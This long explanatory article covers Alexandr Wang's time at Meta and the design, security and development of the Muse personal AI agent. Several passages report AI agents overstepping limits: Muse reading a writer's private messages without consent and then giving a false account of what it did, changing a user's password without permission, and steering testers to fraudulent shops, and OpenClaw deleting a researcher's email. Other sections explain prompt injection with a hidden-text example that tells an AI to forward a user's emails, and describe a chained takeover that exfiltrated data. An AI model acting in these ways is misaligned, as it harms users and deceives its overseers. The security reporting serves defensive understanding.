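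OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted trouble in June 2025. "I don't think that's going to set up a great culture," he said of Meta's offers, as quoted in Business Insider's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill* (2026). Altman was losing staff to Meta and had every reason to discourage more from leaving, but academics who study teams had similar worries. Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School told the Los Angeles Times that putting the most capable people together often produces "jealousy, backstabbing, sabotage". A 2011 study of Wall Street research teams, which Fortune (2025) cited in September, found that beyond a certain number of stars, a team's results became marginally worse. Groysberg's comment and the study both concern rivalry within a team of stars, but the anger at Meta came mostly from outside Wang's team.

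Nor did the money always keep people. Pang left for OpenAI after seven months.

### Job cuts

In August 2025 Meta paused hiring across MSL except for critical roles, and Wang's staff decided which requests qualified. *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (Nusca, 2025) reported that in October the company cut about 600 jobs from its older AI groups while still hiring elsewhere. The people who lost their jobs worked in the organisation Wang ran, which is the clearest link between the layoffs and his division. Cutting the older groups also fitted the advice on talent density in his memo to Zuckerberg.

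The cuts of spring 2026 were far larger and reached well beyond AI research. Meta eliminated about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees to new roles, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that a new Applied AI unit of 6,500 people was in open revolt by June. Meta had drafted experienced engineers into it to label data, the kind of work Wang's old company had hired contractors to do. Even Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called the reorganisation "atrocious".

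Employees also protested against a plan to record their computer use to train AI models. Meta told staff in early June that it would roll back parts of the plan. 杨 later reported that the company had halted the tracking after a security flaw of a kind employees had warned about. Gergely Orosz, who writes about engineering at large technology companies, thought Meta's leaders had wrecked a successful engineering culture within weeks (Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*).

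It is debatable how much of this anger belongs in a profile of Wang. The Financial Times wrote only that his first year "coincided with" the layoffs, which were meant to offset Meta's spending on AI. Zuckerberg decided on that spending, but Wang's team was its most visible beneficiary, and someone who had just lost a job at Instagram to help pay for it would have had little reason to care who had made that decision.

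### Departures

The first to leave were Ethan Knight and Avi Verma, who both went back to OpenAI after less than a month, according to The Decoder (2025), citing Wired. Murphy and colleagues heard that Verma had completed Meta's joining process but never turned up for his first day. Four people also told them that Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, had signed the paperwork to return to OpenAI. Shortly afterwards, Meta named him chief AI scientist. Meta said Zhao had been the scientific lead from the start and that it had waited for the team to be in place before formalizing the title.

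More than half a dozen long-serving employees announced their departures in the same period, including Chaya Nayak, who had spent nine years at the company, and Loredana Crisan, who had spent ten. Meta said some turnover was normal for an organisation of its size. It had also struggled to keep AI researchers before Wang's appointment, and most of the original Llama authors had left by the time he arrived.

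Yann LeCun, the most prominent loss, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to form a start-up, a few months after he began reporting to Wang. Two months later, he called Wang inexperienced in an interview with the Financial Times. He was kinder in that interview than the headlines suggested: "He learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know," he said, as quoted by Ngo (2026) in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*. Salakhutdinov used almost the same words five months later.

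LeCun aimed much of his criticism at Zuckerberg. He said that after Llama 4 Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole GenAI organisation, and he predicted that more people would leave. He denied that Wang had ever really directed his work, saying "you certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do" (*Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*).

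LeCun also disagreed with the new team about the science. He thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and he called Wang's recruits "completely LLM-pilled", meaning they believed in nothing else. He would probably have left under any other head of MSL with the same plan.

### Disputes with other executives

In autumn 2025 Wang privately told people that he disagreed with Cox and Bosworth, according to Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company*, a summary of Tan's report. They disagreed over whether the new team should first catch up with OpenAI and Google or improve Meta's advertising and social media. Six months later, people familiar with leadership discussions similarly told the Financial Times that Wang put better models first, while some other executives wanted to release AI products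 quickly. Several people added that he wanted to keep more of Meta's models proprietary, whereas the company had usually released them for anyone to download.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. Advertising pays for the research, and executives who run the apps have to show that AI makes them better. But a team that keeps stopping to tune advertisements will find it harder to catch up with laboratories that do not. The money at stake added to the tension. According to Witman, Wang recalls that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took him aside many times at a gathering in Hawaii in late 2025 to warn him that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

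Wang reportedly had friction with Zuckerberg too. In August 2025, a person familiar with the matter said Zuckerberg was pressing Wang to reach superintelligence sooner. Meta dismissed the claim as "manufactured tension without basis in fact". That December, NDTV relayed a Financial Times report that Wang had privately called Zuckerberg's close control "suffocating". The first report is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's policy of no deadlines, though he sits a few steps from Wang and could press him without setting a date.

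By July 2026 Bosworth was publicly praising Wang. "I've loved working with him and learned a lot from him already," he told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. This is modest evidence that they had made up, since an executive is unlikely to attack a colleague on a podcast. A month earlier, an associate of Wang's had told the Financial Times that Wang had a rough start at Meta but had "found his groove".

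### Did Muse's launch ease the tension?

There is little evidence from after September 2026. The phrase "for a time" in 星島日報's account of the resentment implies that the worst had passed by October, but the paper did not say when or quote anyone. Relations between Wang and Zuckerberg looked better than in December 2025, when Wang had reportedly been complaining about his boss to associates. Wang told Senra that he particularly admired Zuckerberg's patience during the months of work on Muse, and the two gave their joint podcast interview in October, though they were promoting a product.

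The employees who had complained about pay and layoffs in the summer had less reason to change their minds, because a successful app did not restore the 8,000 jobs or narrow the gap in pay. It could persuade them that Wang's team was capable, which some had doubted in June, when a former Meta AI employee said that Wang and Zuckerberg had "set a pretty low bar" for Muse Spark.

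## What is Muse, and how does it work?

On a phone, Muse looks like an ordinary text conversation. According to Axios, users can name the agent, give it an avatar and choose how it writes. They can message it in the Muse app, on the web or in WhatsApp. Muse does its work on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, a simulated computer that has its own browser and holds the user's data and the program that runs the agent.

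### How Muse would book a trip

Suppose a user writes, "Find me a cheap weekend in Chicago next month and book it." The app sends the message directly to the user's virtual machine, where a program called a harness passes it to Muse Spark with any background the model needs. The model, which runs outside the virtual machine, replies with a command, perhaps to look for free weekends in the user's calendar. The harness carries out the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next command. Booking a trip might take dozens of these rounds. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta's technical description of the system, adds that Muse can launch subagents, which work on parts of a job at the same time. One could compare flights while another looked at hotels.

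Muse reads the calendar through a connector, a link to another service that the user has authorised. Meta built the first connectors with the companies that run the services, and wrote detailed instructions for the model on how to use each one. Muse can also write its own connector if a service has a programming interface. If an airline has no connector, Muse opens the browser on the virtual machine, clicks through the airline's website and fills in the forms while the user can watch. MBI Deep Dives' *First Impression of Muse*, a review in an investment newsletter, found that connectors made Muse much faster but that it could still attempt a task without them.

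The user can close the app while Muse works, because the agent does not run on the phone. Meta says Muse keeps working and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. If every fare to Chicago is too high today, Muse could check again tomorrow.

Once Muse has found a flight and a hotel, it must send any booking through Sentinel, a separate program on the same virtual machine that controls access to the internet and to connected services. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Purchases always go to the user, according to eesel's *What is Meta Muse?* (2026), a summary of Meta's design by a company that sells AI agents for customer support. The job stops, and the app shows the request outside the chat. The user's answer goes to Sentinel without passing through the model, so an attacker who has misled the model cannot use it to fake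 the user's approval.

If the user agrees, Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a single-use card number that works for a short time and only for the specific merchant and amount. Muse never receives the real card number. Link also covers lost or damaged goods, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. At launch, Meta promised Muse would soon work with Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service, and with the password manager 1Password.

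Muse asks before taking sensitive actions, such as sending an email, but goes ahead with low-risk ones that the user has already authorised. It works this way because people who have to approve every click will soon approve everything without reading it, a danger Meta executives told Axios they had in mind. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. They can also let Muse read their email without letting it send any.

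### What Muse remembers, and how it starts work unasked

Muse stores what it learns about its user and uses it later. In one of Meta's examples, it turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. In another, it recalls which friends have dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations, even if the user mentioned the restrictions only once, months earlier.

Muse can also use stored details to start tasks without being asked. Meta's publicity shows it pointing out that Halloween is coming up and offering to order costumes. It does other unprompted work on a schedule the user sets. The reviewer at MBI Deep Dives had Muse sort email at five every morning, pick out the messages that most needed a reply, and send a reminder at six in the evening about any still unanswered.

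The controls Meta announced for Muse are only for account holders, who can tell it to forget something and can read a log of everything it has done and plans to do. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, objected that Muse's memory can fill up with information about relatives, friends and contacts who may never have used it. In the dinner party example, a guest who told the host about an allergy did not agree to have Meta's servers store it.

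### Inside Muse Secure VM

Meta calls each user's virtual machine a Muse Secure VM. It runs the Linux operating system, and other people's agents cannot reach it. It is the main store for everything the user puts into Muse, including the credentials for connected services. Sheasha writes that limited data leaves the machine for running the model and for telemetry, which usually means technical records of how software is performing.

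Meta designed the machine assuming that someone may attack the agent through the material it reads. The agent, its tools and the user's working files sit in an isolated compartment called the runtime cell. Programs inside the cell can have full administrator rights there, but they have only an ordinary user's rights on the rest of the machine. They also have a separate file system, and Meta has blocked some operating-system functions.

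The credentials and the safety programs are outside the cell. When Muse logs in to a website, it handles a stand-in for the password, never the password itself. This applies even to passwords the user types into Muse's browser. Another program outside the cell uses a separate set of AI models to check what goes to and from Muse Spark for dangerous requests and signs of attack.

One commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, quoted by eesel, was no fan of Meta but found Muse's workings easier to see than those of ChatGPT or Claude, because the app lets people open the agent's instruction files.

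### Can Meta see the data?

The barriers protect users from each other and from outsiders, but not from Meta. David Singleton, who runs engineering for consumer products at MSL, has acknowledged that Meta could technically access people's Muse data, though company policy forbids it.

Meta's promise about advertising is also a matter of policy. The company says Muse does not share a user's conversations or the data on the virtual machine with its advertising systems, and there are no advertisements in Muse. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* pointed out that Meta can revoke such commitments and earns most of its revenue from knowing what people want. A Hacker News commenter wondered how long this statement would stay on Meta's website.

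By default, Meta can use people's requests to train its models, though they can opt out. Someone who has read only the promise about advertising could easily assume that Meta does not train on Muse conversations.

Part of Meta's reply is that users decide what Muse can access. The National (2026) quoted Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, making this point, and noted that critics had accused earlier Meta products of lacking the same qualities he claimed for Muse. Users can disconnect any service at any time, which stops Muse from using it in future but does not address the concerns of people who distrust Meta with what Muse has already read.

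Meta's stronger reply is Muse Confidential VM, a version it said it would introduce before the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, so Meta could not read the contents. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, is working with Meta on it. Meta plans to let selected security firms audit the source code and to publish the finished program files, along with a log that lets users check that they are connected to the genuine software. Until that version is available, users have to rely on Meta's assurances.

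### Hostile text on web pages

An attacker can try to manipulate an agent without access to Meta's systems by placing instructions in a web page the agent reads. This is called prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the page's contents in the same form, as text, and cannot always distinguish between them. For example, a hotel's page might contain a line, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI assistant to forward the reader's latest emails to a certain address. An agent might follow that instruction, which a person would not notice. Meta's security guidance for agents lists leaks of private data and unwanted actions in the user's name among the possible results.

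Willison, the programmer who noted the arrival of Muse Code, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. A useful personal agent has all three. To book a trip, for example, Muse would probably need to read the user's calendar, visit unfamiliar websites and send details to an airline.

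Meta has several defences. It trained the model to recognise injected instructions, and the harness labels text from untrusted sources. Classifiers that the agent cannot reach and conventional code then check the results. If all of that fails, Sentinel should still catch the stolen emails on their way out. According to eesel, Sentinel tracks whether an outgoing request has touched private data. If it has, the request loses any automatic permission and the user has to decide. In the hotel example, the user would see a request to send emails to a stranger and would presumably refuse.

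This works less well against subtler attacks. An attacker could hide a line saying that one hotel is by far the best, and Muse might then recommend it. No private data would leak, and the user would see a normal purchase request and approve it. One Hacker News commenter made the same point using the example of asking Muse to read Reddit and pick a soda.

Muse "can and will still make mistakes", Sheasha writes, though Meta expects its safety systems to make them rarer and less harmful. On launch day, Meta opened its Muse bug bounty to everyone, offering up to $300,000 for a valid report and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user.

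### Flaws and incidents since launch

Researchers found serious flaws within weeks. On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed one in Muse's Mac app. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes how malware already running on someone's Mac could change a hidden setting, redirect the app's dictation traffic and capture the token that controls the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to find the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting.

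An attacker would first have needed malware on the victim's computer, which limits the danger. But malware on a Mac normally cannot locate the owner's phone, and Muse gave it a way to do so. Columbus also found that companies' security teams had no central way to see what Muse could access, which is a problem for any employer whose staff connect their work accounts.

Four days later, The Information reported a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine and exposed sensitive personal information. An outside researcher had found it through the bug bounty program. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) reports that Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning inside Muse.

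Muse has also misbehaved on its own. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* reported that Muse went through a writer's texts without consent and then gave a false account of what it was doing. A single case cannot show how common this is. The false account may be more worrying than the intrusion, because most people will rely on Muse's descriptions of its work and seldom check the log.

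The most serious finding came on 20 November, when the security company NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could take over Muse (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta Muse*). NebuSec chained together three weaknesses, the first in the built-in browser. In a laboratory test, the researchers sent the user's chat history and stored memories to an outside server without triggering an approval request, and they could alter both. Finally, they reached the store that holds the logins for connected accounts.

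Meta's design relies on Sentinel to stop private data from leaving without approval and on the runtime cell to keep a compromised agent away from the credentials. Both defences failed in that test. NebuSec said that no real users were affected and that Meta had fixed all the flaws before publication, but Meta had not publicly confirmed this when Cornelißen wrote. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the finding in English two days later in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*.

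### Prices, availability and additions

Muse launched for adults in the United States, on iPhone, Android and the web. There are three tiers.

| Tier | Price per month | What Meta or the press said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | up to 100 million tokens a week |
| Power | $20 | for people who want to do more |
| Maximum | $100 | for people who want to do more |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and 100 million of them would fill hundreds of long novels. But an agent uses tokens quickly because the model may reread much of its material at every step. If a task took 100 steps and the model read 50,000 tokens at each one, it would use 5 million tokens, so the free allowance would cover 20 such tasks a week. Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users, and that subscriptions help cover the computing costs of the heaviest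 users.

A Mac app followed the phone versions in September, and Meta featured Muse at its Connect event on the 23rd. Support for Meta's AI glasses was "coming soon" at launch. The iPad version arrived on 7 October, a few weeks after the iPhone and Mac versions (Hardy, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI agent app comes to iPad*).

The same update aimed Muse at small businesses. *Meta launches Muse for iPad following weeks as the top iPhone app* (Hall, 2026) reproduces the release notes, which list new connectors for tools such as QuickBooks (accounts), Dropbox (files), Figma and Canva (design), and Zoom (meetings). Users can also connect the note-taking apps Notion and Granola. Meta suggested giving Muse a business goal and letting it plan marketing, prepare client pitches and create product pages. *Meta's Muse Comes to iPad With Business App Connectors* (Levytam, 2026) notes that such tasks still require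 the user's approval.

Muse's connectors also include Meta ad accounts. Muse itself shows no ads, but a shop owner can now link it to the account the shop uses to buy ads from Meta.

### What reviewers found

The harshest early test was PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help*. In Muse's first days, the payments-news site gave it three errands: reordering six rolls of toilet paper from Amazon, ordering a pizza from Domino's and booking a table through the restaurant service Resy. Muse completed none of them. Buying the toilet paper directly took less than 30 seconds. PYMNTS compared Muse to "an intern who needs detailed instructions", but did not blame the model's reasoning. Muse needed Amazon credentials before it could see past orders, Gmail and Calendar each required a separate authorisation, and the payments did not go through.

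PYMNTS tested only three errands, and they happened to be hard ones for an agent. Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, so even a perfect agent could have trouble there. A person with a saved card and an order history can also reorder toilet paper very quickly. PYMNTS was measuring first use, and much of the set-up happens only once.

Others had better luck. Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, tried the agent for a few days and found "very little learning curve". This is consistent with PYMNTS's experience, since telling Muse what to do is easy but giving it the access it needs takes longer. AInauten, an AI news site, summarised a test by The Verge in which shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, but the tester found that Muse had gathered far more personal information than expected.

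Muse did especially well at searching email. The MBI Deep Dives reviewer liked that it could search all of their Gmail to find a date. A Hacker News user asked it to sort out a booking that the airline SAS had got wrong, and Muse found the airline's emails confirming that SAS had already refunded the food charges. The user said they would never have found time to do it themselves.

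## How was Muse built, and what was Wang's part?

Wang gave the fullest account of how Meta built Muse in a 72-minute interview with David Senra, "Creating Muse: The Fastest-Growing AI Product Since ChatGPT", released on 11 October 2026, the day after the Globes profile. 虎嗅网 published a Chinese translation a week later. Most of the detail about Meta's method comes from Wang alone, and he had a product to promote. Two other sources provide a partial check on his account. The New York Times reported in October on the decisions behind the launch, and Mona Sarantakos, who leads the Muse product team, gave her first podcast interview in November.

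### A goal without a product

In July 2025, shortly after reorganising Meta's AI work, Zuckerberg published a 616-word memo on "personal superintelligence". Wang told Senra that he, Friedman and other colleagues had helped write it, and that it outlined some of what Muse became.

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told the Times that his team had always wanted to make something like Muse but at first could not have said what it would look like. His remarks appear in 凤凰网's *Meta发布AI智能体Muse* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Times report. The new AI team's first product, released in September 2025, was Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos rather than a personal agent. Critics immediately attacked it for its low quality.

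Meanwhile, Wang's researchers were building a model. He described the process to Senra as a production line that takes many months. Engineers set up the computing systems, prepare the data and train the model in stages. A lab that started in the summer of 2025 was unlikely to have a competitive model before 2026, whatever product it planned.

### Friedman, Wang and OpenClaw

The idea for the product came from outside Meta. In November 2025 the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, an open-source agent that could write code and operate a computer by itself. Anyone could download and change it, and it spread quickly among developers in Silicon Valley. Wang also says Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model made the potential of agents obvious at the start of 2026.

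Friedman was probably the first person at MSL to use OpenClaw, according to Wang, and he trusted it with almost everything. When he told it he wanted to drink more water, it watched him through his home cameras and sent him a picture of himself drinking, with a word of praise. Another time, while he was discussing how to sleep better, OpenClaw changed his self-driving Tesla's destination to a grocery shop so that he could buy magnesium tablets. Wang said Friedman's experience was somewhere between excitement and fear.

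Wang took the reaction seriously because Friedman had a good record of spotting new tools early. He had been one of Stripe's first customers and had helped launch GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type. When Wang installed OpenClaw himself, Friedman was beside him and gave him a prompt telling the agent to analyze its user's psychology. OpenClaw could read Wang's email and many of his photos, and it asked one probing question after another. Wang said it felt like three years of therapy in one conversation. For several weeks the two men spent nearly all their spare time with their agents.

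Friedman ordered 200 Mac minis, the small Apple desktop computers on which many people ran OpenClaw, and stacked them outside his office for employees to take. He also messaged Sarantakos to suggest she try OpenClaw. She spent a weekend setting it up on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer her husband had found, and connected it to her email, calendar and home automation. By Monday morning, with hardly any instructions, the agent had sorted the week's notices from her children's schools and written her a briefing. She told Friedman they should build this, according to 凤凰网's *首次专访Muse负责人* (2026), a Chinese account of her interview on Lenny's Podcast.

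These experiences also showed what would keep ordinary customers from using OpenClaw. Few people would spend a weekend setting up a computer to sort school notices, and OpenClaw could be dangerous. In February, an agent running on the work computer of Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, began deleting her email. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

Zuckerberg drew the same conclusion about set-up, telling Alex Heath in Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* that he did not expect billions of people to buy a powerful desktop computer and configure it at home. Heath called the finished Muse "essentially OpenClaw for normies", which fairly describes its debt to OpenClaw. Meta did not invent the personal agent, and its executives have been open about where they first came across one.

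### The board papers and the first prototype

In February 2026, Wang and Friedman each wrote papers for Meta's board of directors before a board meeting. Wang argued that a very capable agent might be the final form of the consumer product. Friedman made the case for something like OpenClaw in "The Claw's the Law". The title of his other paper, "Trust Is a Must", became a slogan inside the team, and Sarantakos still used it when she described the months of security work.

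After choosing a direction, the team built a prototype in one to two weeks and showed it to the board. Alex Cornell, the lead designer, made the first version, which already had a sleepy little creature that woke when the app opened. Cornell had generated the creature with a simple prompt and named it Jolly Bot, after a nickname for his daughter. The prototype also included an early version of Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device with a small touchscreen and a fingerprint sensor that wakes the agent. Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026) credits the finished Charm, which came out in December, to a separate design studio led by Alan Dye and Billy Sorrentino, whom Meta had hired from Apple.

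The Times reported that the Muse prototype relied on Anthropic's models rather than Meta's own until Wang's researchers had Muse Spark ready in April. Wang's main work at Meta therefore contributed little to the prototype, though he had helped make the case for it.

Wang says choosing a personal agent went against the mood of the industry. Anthropic was far ahead in AI coding, its sales were growing very fast, and many people believed coding agents were the only AI product that mattered. Wang thought Meta was better at consumer products, and its apps reached 3.5 billion people a day. Meta still released Muse Code in August, a month before Muse, so the February decision was about which product had priority in the lab's plans.

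### A table of more than 100 behaviours

Wang said the prototype occasionally did something delightful but usually worked badly and often broke. He thought this was also why enthusiasm for OpenClaw had faded after peaking early in the year. Many people had enjoyed one astonishing moment with their agent and then grown tired of its mistakes.

To make Muse dependable, the team made a table of more than 100 specific things that an ideal personal agent should do. For each one, the researchers devised an evaluation, which gives the model sample tasks and scores the results. They set a minimum score for release and a higher score for doing the job well, then worked out how to train the model to improve. At each review, they looked through the table for weak scores and checked that those were rising.

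Meta has not published the table, but Wang mentioned some of what mattered most in use, including whether the agent came back to the user when it needed direction. In a made-up example of a row for that behaviour, researchers might write 500 requests, half of them missing something essential, such as "Invite David to dinner" from a user who knows two Davids. The model earns a point if it asks which David the user means, and loses one if it asks an unnecessary question about a clear request. If it scores 81 percent and the minimum is 95, the researchers could train it on thousands of similar requests, rewarding the right choice each time, and then run the test again with new ones.

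They would also have to run the other tests again, because improving the weakest result can push another below its minimum. A model that learns to ask more questions may start to interrupt simple jobs, and one trained to finish every job may stop asking permission. This problem is common in training models, and it probably explains some of the time it took to get from an agent that could do most things to one that met every standard.

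Sarantakos gave a similar reason for writing the tests in-house, saying the industry's published benchmarks were not demanding enough for a product that takes real actions for its users. She had previously worked on a Meta chatbot where most conversations were one question and one answer. Muse users go back and forth many times over much longer jobs. To study these longer exchanges, her team used groups of agents to analyse large numbers of real conversations, create artificial ones and report what they found.

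She did not describe a table of 100 rows, however. That detail, and the scores that follow from it, rest on Wang's word.

### Why 80 passes were not enough

During training, researchers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test and release if they are good enough. Wang said many checkpoints met the standard on about 80 rows and missed it on about 20. The team did not release them. The first checkpoint to pass every row was a specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3.

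A score of 80 out of 100 is less reassuring for an agent than for a student in an exam, because one errand may need many different abilities, and doing one part well doesn't make up for failing another. When an agent books a holiday, for example, a charming message is no use if it goes to the wrong hotel. Suppose a job draws on five of 100 behaviours at random, and 20 of the 100 are below standard. Only about a third of such jobs would avoid all the weak ones.

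Small differences in reliability also grow over a long task. The following figures are another illustration, not measurements of Muse. They assume a task with 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that a 20-step task succeeds | Chance that ten such tasks all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

The middle column is the first figure raised to the 20th power. An agent that gets 98 percent of steps right would fail at one task in three. Raising its accuracy to 99.5 percent would cut the failures to about one in ten. The last column is closer to what a customer notices over a week or two. At 98 percent, almost nobody would get through ten tasks without a failure.

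In practice, the steps are not independent. An agent that opens the wrong page can notice and go back, which makes long tasks more likely to succeed than the table suggests. But an agent that misunderstands the request at the start can carry out the next 19 steps correctly and still fail the task. Even so, the arithmetic helps explain why Wang's team spent months on improvements that would hardly show in a demonstration.

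Wang connects this to trust. He expects people to give an agent a small task first and to try a harder one only if that works. If he is right, an early failure hurts Meta beyond the one task, because the user may never try the jobs an agent is most useful for.

### Trials with employees and new users

A team that trains a model to pass tests it wrote itself can be misled by the scores, which may rise because the model has learned the kind of question the researchers like to ask. Wang said the team considered both the table and how the model felt to use when deciding to release it.

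The team repeatedly watched new users download Muse and start from nothing. Wang said developers had used agents for some time, but most people had only met chatbots and needed an introduction to software that would act for them. The team also ran A/B tests, in which groups of users are assigned different versions of the model so that researchers can compare the results. The tests showed that people's experience was extremely sensitive to the model's quality. Users noticed how consistently it finished a job and how clearly it explained itself.

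Sarantakos divides the seven months into three phases. In the first, a handful of people worked out what the product was and worried little about reliability or security. In the second, the team focused on both and repeatedly attacked its own product to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. In the third, Meta employees and some outside testers used Muse throughout the summer. Sarantakos had predicted that people would mainly want help with productivity, health and personal finance, and was surprised that the employees kept using it to shop.

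Testing was informal for a company of Meta's size. Sarantakos said there were no formal project reviews. Someone would walk into a room with a new prototype, put it on a colleague's phone and let them try it.

Zuckerberg tested Muse himself by putting cameras in his gym and asking it to criticise his mixed martial arts during the one-minute breaks between rounds. The agent has to pick out frames from the video, judge his balance and position, and reply in time to be useful. He complained to it that 30 seconds was too slow. He had done the same with OpenClaw before Muse worked. In October he told the podcast Cheeky Pint that this had become a kind of evaluation for the product, and Wang, who was with him, said he had not known that.

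### When was Muse ready?

Wang explains the seven months by saying that Meta waited to release Muse until a model had passed all the tests and the product felt right. Others at Meta remember a different obstacle.

Shah said Meta could have released a version in April but delayed it to make it more secure, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*. Vu Tran, a member of the Muse team, wrote in a September post that the product had been nearly finished in May. Tran, who had founded a start-up, wanted to release Muse quickly, ahead of any competitor, and fix it afterwards, but Zuckerberg insisted on dealing with privacy and security first. 字母榜's *汪滔交底* (2026), a Chinese article on the Senra interview, presents Tran's post alongside Wang's version. Within days of the launch, Zuckerberg said publicly that Meta had held Muse back for months, according to Business Times'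 *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026).

If Muse was nearly finished in May, the table cannot have been the only thing delaying it, since no checkpoint passed every row until Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta made public on 2 September. Perhaps Shah and Tran meant that the app worked, while Wang meant that the model worked reliably enough. The standard may also have risen as the team learned more. Sarantakos said they thought several times that they were almost ready, but each time something delayed them. Her account fits both explanations and is probably the closest to the truth.

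The reason the delay ended is more disputed. In August an agent from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, was becoming popular. Three people who knew about the meeting told the Times that Zuckerberg, worried about losing the lead, called in Wang and Friedman and said Muse could be released despite the risks. Two of the three said Wang and Friedman knew about problems in recent tests, including one in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. In trials with employees it had sometimes disobeyed instructions or led people towards fraudulent shops. Meta denies that Instinct prompted the launch and points to the months of delay as evidence of its caution.

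On launch day Katie Paul of Reuters also reported that Meta had released Muse, known inside the company as Hatch, despite internal concerns about how it handled sensitive data. Two news organisations independently reported concerns that are missing from Wang's account, in which the model finally passed every test.

They do not prove that story false. A minimum score allows some failures, and a test with only a few hundred examples can miss a rare one. If an agent misused a password once in 10,000 tasks, most tests would miss it, but a million tasks a day would produce about 100 cases. Still, "all the tests passed" is a claim about the tests Meta chose and the passing scores it set. It does not show whether anyone had decided the remaining dangers were acceptable, and the Times's sources say Zuckerberg did.

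### How many people built it

Fewer than 200 people worked on Muse, counting both the model and the product, according to Wang. He admitted that this sounds like a lot but said it was very small for a large company. Meta's executives knew that Muse might be one of their most important products of the year, and they deliberately kept other departments from joining the project. Wang said that when departments rush to join a project like this, the result is usually like Frankenstein's monster, with every product manager sewing on a part.

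This matches the advice on small, talented teams that Wang gave Zuckerberg in 2025. The number is also flattering, and it depends on who is counted. Wang has more than 200 direct reports, so some of them cannot have worked on Muse. The figure presumably also leaves out the people who ran Meta's data centres and the employees who tested the app over the summer. But a core team of that size is consistent with Sarantakos's description of engineers carrying prototypes from room to room.

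### What Wang, Friedman and Zuckerberg each did

The Times reported that Wang was responsible for the models and Friedman for the product. Sarantakos, who worked with both men and had no obvious reason to favour either, described their roles in much the same way.

Even on that narrower description, Wang's contribution was substantial. He led development of Muse Spark and made personal agents one of the first priorities when planning the models, rather than having his researchers try to catch up with Anthropic at coding. Zuckerberg said on Cheeky Pint that Wang also insisted from the beginning on strong multimodal models, which can work with images and video as well as text. Zuckerberg thought this was especially important for what people do with Meta's products, and his martial arts coach could not work without it. Sarantakos praised Wang for changing his priorities when circumstances required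 it and for thinking about how research results would fit into the product.

Friedman has a better claim than Wang to credit for the product. He found OpenClaw first, drew in Wang and Sarantakos, wrote two of the three board papers that Wang described and, according to the Times, presented Muse to the board. Sarantakos said he was part of the team, then corrected herself and said he was the team. Wang told Senra that if one person had to represent the thinking behind the product, it would be Friedman. This is one of the most believable claims in the interview, because Wang was passing up credit that many listeners would have given him.

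When Friedman joined Meta in July 2025, he wrote on X that his job was to make AI products that billions of people would love to use, and that it would take time. He reposted the message when Muse came out and added, "I hope you like it!"

Zuckerberg paid for the work, set the original goal and, with Friedman, recruited Moxie Marlinspike to work on the encrypted version of Muse's virtual machine. He recalled asking Wang, "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?" in late 2025, when Meta was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion, a figure he gave loosely, and neither man had seen the finished models.

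Zuckerberg also changed the product. Sarantakos said the team had focused too much on whether Muse could carry out tasks, and that he brought them back to what users wanted from their lives. If Muse had someone's goals and ran all day, it did not have to wait for instructions. She remembered the engineers' excitement as they thought of ways to make it act unprompted. She had expected someone from marketing to replace the creature, Jolly, with a proper logo, and the matter was still unsettled about a week before the launch. Zuckerberg helped to save Jolly by saying he liked it.

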